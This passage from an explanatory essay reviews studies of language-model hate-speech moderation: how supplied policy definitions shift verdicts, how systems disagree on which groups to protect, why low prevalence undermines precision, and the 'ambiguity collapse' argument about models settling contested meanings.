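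c + i = 11.3 and c − i = 1.7,

so the definition corrected about 6.5% of all answers and spoiled about 4.8%.

The researchers also added labelled examples and had a program search for better prompts. Together, the changes to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes the models had made without help, and 20.8% of the mistakes made with a reported confidence above 90%.

Another part of the study counts against reading these results as a sign that the models mostly ignored the definitions. In it, Casanova and colleagues gave the models definitions taken from other datasets. The narrow definitions required an attack on an identity such as race or religion, while the broad ones covered any disruptive behaviour.

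| Definition supplied | Answers changed | Flagged too few (−) or too many (+) | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 11.3% | reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech, from a dataset of Fox News comments | 17.5% | −7.2 points | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| Hate speech, from a dataset of tweets | 23.1% | −12.1 points | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| General toxicity | 9.2% | +8.8 points | 81.1% | 85.0% |
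| Toxicity in gaming | 13.3% | +13.1 points | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The models responded to the definitions in the expected direction, but their confidence hardly changed. An editor who pasted in the wrong policy therefore wouldn't find out from the confidence scores. This isn't obviously a fault in the models, since a human moderator can also be sure that a comment breaks a rule without being sure that it is the right rule.

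The definition from the Fox News dataset gave slightly better results overall than the datasets' own definitions. This may be because the raters didn't apply their datasets' definitions consistently, as Khurana and colleagues found with remarks about men. If so, a model can score lower by following a definition more faithfully than the raters did.

The study also offers a quick way to choose a model. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation resembled each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset. After allowing for differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.41, so the resemblance accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. A newspaper could use this method to draw up a shortlist, but should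 still test the shortlisted models.

### Newer models and smaller questions

The models in that study were fairly old by 2026. In October of that year, Paschalides and colleagues tested newer ones, including several "decision models", which accept a written criterion and choose among specified answers. They ran six decision-model configurations and CoPE on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition, for 28 comparisons. Adding the definition significantly raised agreement with the labels in eight comparisons, significantly lowered it in eight, and had an inconclusive effect in twelve. CoPE was built to apply supplied policies, but adding the definition lowered its agreement on three of the four datasets.

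Adding the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts. One small model changed its verdict on 21% of the texts in the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, correcting an error on 7% of the texts and introducing one on 14%. Another changed almost a fifth of its verdicts on the same dataset, but its overall score moved by less than a point. A newspaper that checked only the overall score would conclude that the definition made no difference, even though many of its readers would have noticed the changed verdicts.

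The study also included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but not in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger commercial models use definitions better. With the definition supplied, Sol reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 on HateCheck's short test sentences but only 0.68 on the Measuring Hate Speech comments. When asked to sort HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal, it called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. A simple word-counting classifier trained on HateXplain's labels did slightly better at this task (0.64 against 0.60). The definition given to Sol for this task was a stand-in, because HateXplain had adopted Davidson's three categories without confirming their exact definition. The word-counting classifier may have learnt the raters' habits, which were not written into any definition.

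Paschalides and colleagues also tried splitting each definition into questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combining the answers with a fixed rule. This resembles collecting feature labels from people. Outside HateCheck, splitting the definitions improved the results in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened them in 11. One model, Laya, caught 55% of the hateful texts in the Dynamically Generated set when asked directly, but only 28% when the rule also required a yes to a question about intent, because it often answered no to that question for hateful texts. The method does let editors see which answer determined a classification, so they could find that Laya's answers about intent were the problem and drop that question.

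None of these experiments directly measures how faithfully a model follows a policy, because they all score the model against labels that people made. Paschalides and colleagues acknowledge this. For example, "White men are trash" isn't hateful under the Dynamically Generated set's definition, so a model that allows it is following the policy even if people labeled it hateful.

A better test would use two policies that differ in one clause, and only comments whose verdict depends on that clause. One policy could protect people of every race, and the other only racial minorities. A model that follows its instructions should flag the sentence about white men under the first policy and allow it under the second. People who disagree about which policy is right could still agree on what each one requires, so this test mostly avoids the problem of contested labels.

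### The same sentence in seven systems

Two newspapers with the same concerns could get different verdicts because they use different systems. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. They used sentences about 125 groups, so they could change the target of a sentence and keep the rest the same.

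The systems agreed most about attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, according to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*. They disagreed much more about groups defined by education, social class or special interests. Scores for one hateful sentence about "woke people" varied widely between systems, and another about Christians scored very high in one system and much lower in another.

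This pattern looks more like a disagreement about whom to protect than like random error. Most official definitions mention race and sexual orientation, but few mention education, and presumably few would cover cyclists. Fasching and Lelkes also attribute the variation to systematic differences in where the systems draw the line. With systems that accept a policy, which Perspective doesn't, a newspaper could remove some of this variation by listing the protected groups in its policy.

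The systems also disagreed on test sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful despite the compliment, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment. Either choice is defensible, since the first protects people who are hurt by the word in any sentence and the second makes more room for people who have reclaimed it.

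OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several successors to the general models tested, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The comparison would be easy to repeat with current models and a shared policy. If the disagreement about "woke people" disappeared when the policy specified whether political groups count, that would mean the systems had differed mainly in their default definitions.

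A model's answer can also change when the prompt is changed in ways unrelated to the policy. Li and colleagues tested five prompts and found that the choice affected ChatGPT's performance. Paschalides and colleagues cite research in which verdicts on hate speech varied with geographical cues and with the persona a model was told to adopt. In the *SMARTER* study, adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.50 to 0.29, with large differences between runs. Anyone who adds examples to clarify a policy should therefore retest the whole prompt.

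### Ordinary posts, where hate is rare

Most test sets contain far more hate than a newspaper or social network would normally see. In the four datasets used by Paschalides and colleagues, between 24% and 69% of the texts were hateful. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a more realistic test by using random samples of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries. Three raters labelled every tweet, following detailed guidelines. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

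Rarity alone makes moderation much harder. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 posts are hateful, and that a classifier catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 hateful posts and 495 of the 9,900 others, so the share of flagged posts that are hateful is

80 / (80 + 495) = 14%.

At HateDay's average of 0.7%, about 10% of the flagged posts would be hateful. For half of the flagged posts to be hateful in the first case, the classifier could wrongly flag only 80 of the 9,900 other posts, or 0.8%. The choice of definition therefore matters a lot. If a slightly broader definition made the model flag one more harmless post in every hundred, it would add 99 false alarms, more than the 80 hateful posts the model catches.

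Tonneau and colleagues report average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the percentage of posts that are hateful. The table compares the best classifier trained specifically for the task with two prompted language models. In every language except German, that classifier was the one Perspective uses to score attacks on identity.

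| Language | Llama 3.1 with a prompt | Aya 23 with a prompt | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.3% | 5.3% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 7.6% | 34.1% |
| German | 5.8% | 5.9% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 2.2% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 2.5% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 1.2% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| English | 4.6% | 3.5% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.5% (a language Perspective didn't support) |

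Across systems, languages and countries, average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. These figures exaggerate how much worse the classifiers do on HateDay. About 69% of HateCheck's English sentences are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 69% there, but under 1% on a typical HateDay sample. Still, platforms have to moderate the posts they actually get, and the best classifier did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% on any HateDay sample.

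Some of the failures came from the familiar difficulty of telling hateful from offensive language. Offensive tweets made up almost a third of the 50 that the best classifier ranked highest in each sample. Other failures may have occurred because the model and the raters' guidelines differed on which groups can be targets of hate speech. The guidelines evidently included political groups, since one of the examples of a hateful tweet is "Greens are vermin". In the German sample, 66% of the hate was political, so a model that labels only attacks on things people can't control as hate speech could easily miss most of it.

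The two prompted models had eight billion parameters each, which was small even for 2024, and the researchers chose them partly because they had limited computing power. Current models would probably do much better, but it's hard to predict how much better from their scores on HateCheck, because a classifier can score very well there and still wrongly flag too many posts when only one in a hundred is hateful. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the public models they tested weren't fit to remove posts automatically, and that people would have to review a great many flagged posts to catch a large share of the hateful ones.

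### The argument about ambiguity collapse

Even a model that makes no obvious mistakes might apply a word like "hateful" in an objectionable way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about its meaning. If the newspaper's policy bans demeaning comments without explaining the term, the remark about council flats isn't demeaning on one reading, because its tone is mild, but it is on another, because it treats migrants as people who take what belongs to others. If a model answers "allow", the editors can't tell from its answer that the second reading exists.

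They compare this with the philosopher Rowan Bell's account of thick concepts that seem purely descriptive. "Obesity", for example, sounds like a medical measurement but carries judgements about discipline and worth. Similarly, a model's verdict can look like a report of what "demeaning" means even though it depends on a contested view of how people should treat each other.

Majority votes and toxicity scores also hide the other readings, so one could object that moderation worked this way long before language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that language models differ from people and institutions in three ways: they are cheap enough to apply one reading to an enormous number of cases, people tend to treat their fluent answers as final, and nobody identifiable has to justify the reading or hear an appeal.

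The reply is only partly convincing for moderation. Perspective was already applying one reading on a very large scale, and a newspaper can employ someone to hear readers' appeals whatever program it uses. The argument seems stronger where people used to do the interpreting. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention an American judge who used ChatGPT to explore whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". A judge would normally compare several meanings of the word and publish reasons for choosing one.

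They also deny that agreement between models would solve the problem. If all seven systems had given the sentence about Christians the same score, a disputed reading could have looked like the only one. This seems right, because agreement between models that learnt from much the same text is no better evidence of validity than agreement between five raters from the same office.

### Whether a written policy answers it

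The editors can avoid some of the collapse by deciding themselves how to interpret the definition. If the policy states that claims about migrants taking public housing count as demeaning, readers can challenge that sentence and ask its author to defend it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a definition can deal with a word's multiple meanings, but point out that it doesn't always settle borderline cases. Suppose the newspaper defines "demeaning" as treating people as inferior because of their nationality. That definition doesn't settle whether "Typical migrants, first in the queue" is demeaning. If the program permits only "flag" and "allow", the model still has to choose one. "Inferior" is itself evaluative, and so are most of the words that would help to explain it.

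The editors could instead write a list of banned claims, as Hateval's creators did. This would leave less to interpretation, but the list would miss any insult they hadn't thought of. They could add "and similar remarks" to catch these, but somebody would then have to decide what is similar, as we would expect from Elstein and Hurka's account of thick words.

A further problem with the reply is that a published policy makes a decision open to dispute only to the extent that the policy caused the decision. In the experiments by Casanova and colleagues, on average about two thirds of the models' original mistakes persisted under every kind of added instruction. Someone whose comment is removed may therefore find that it complies with the policy and be unable to tell whether the rule was unclear or the model applied its own notion of hate instead. Asking the model to explain its decision won't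 settle this, for the same reason that the explanations in *SMARTER* wouldn't.

The written policy moves the contested choice from the raters to an editor. When ten raters labelled the remark about council flats, the three migrants who objected left a record, provided that somebody kept the individual labels. An editor who writes a sentence about housing decides for everyone, and the policy doesn't record who would have disagreed. Raters still have some influence, because many language models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, but the newspaper is unlikely to know who those people were.

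Willner has described a way to find the comments that a policy doesn't settle. The model judges each comment under several paraphrases of the policy, and if the verdicts differ, the comment goes back to the policy's writers, who can decide the case and perhaps improve the wording. This makes the model's sensitivity to wording useful, and it needn't be expensive. In the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, classifying 1,000 short texts cost about 3 cents with Jev, the cheapest hosted decision model, and $1.18 with GPT-6 Sol. Using five paraphrases would raise the costs to roughly 17 cents and $5.90.

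The method can find only the comments on which the paraphrases lead to different answers. If the policy doesn't mention political parties and a model doesn't count attacks on them as hate, the model may allow "Greens are vermin" under all five versions, and the method won't flag the comment for the editors.
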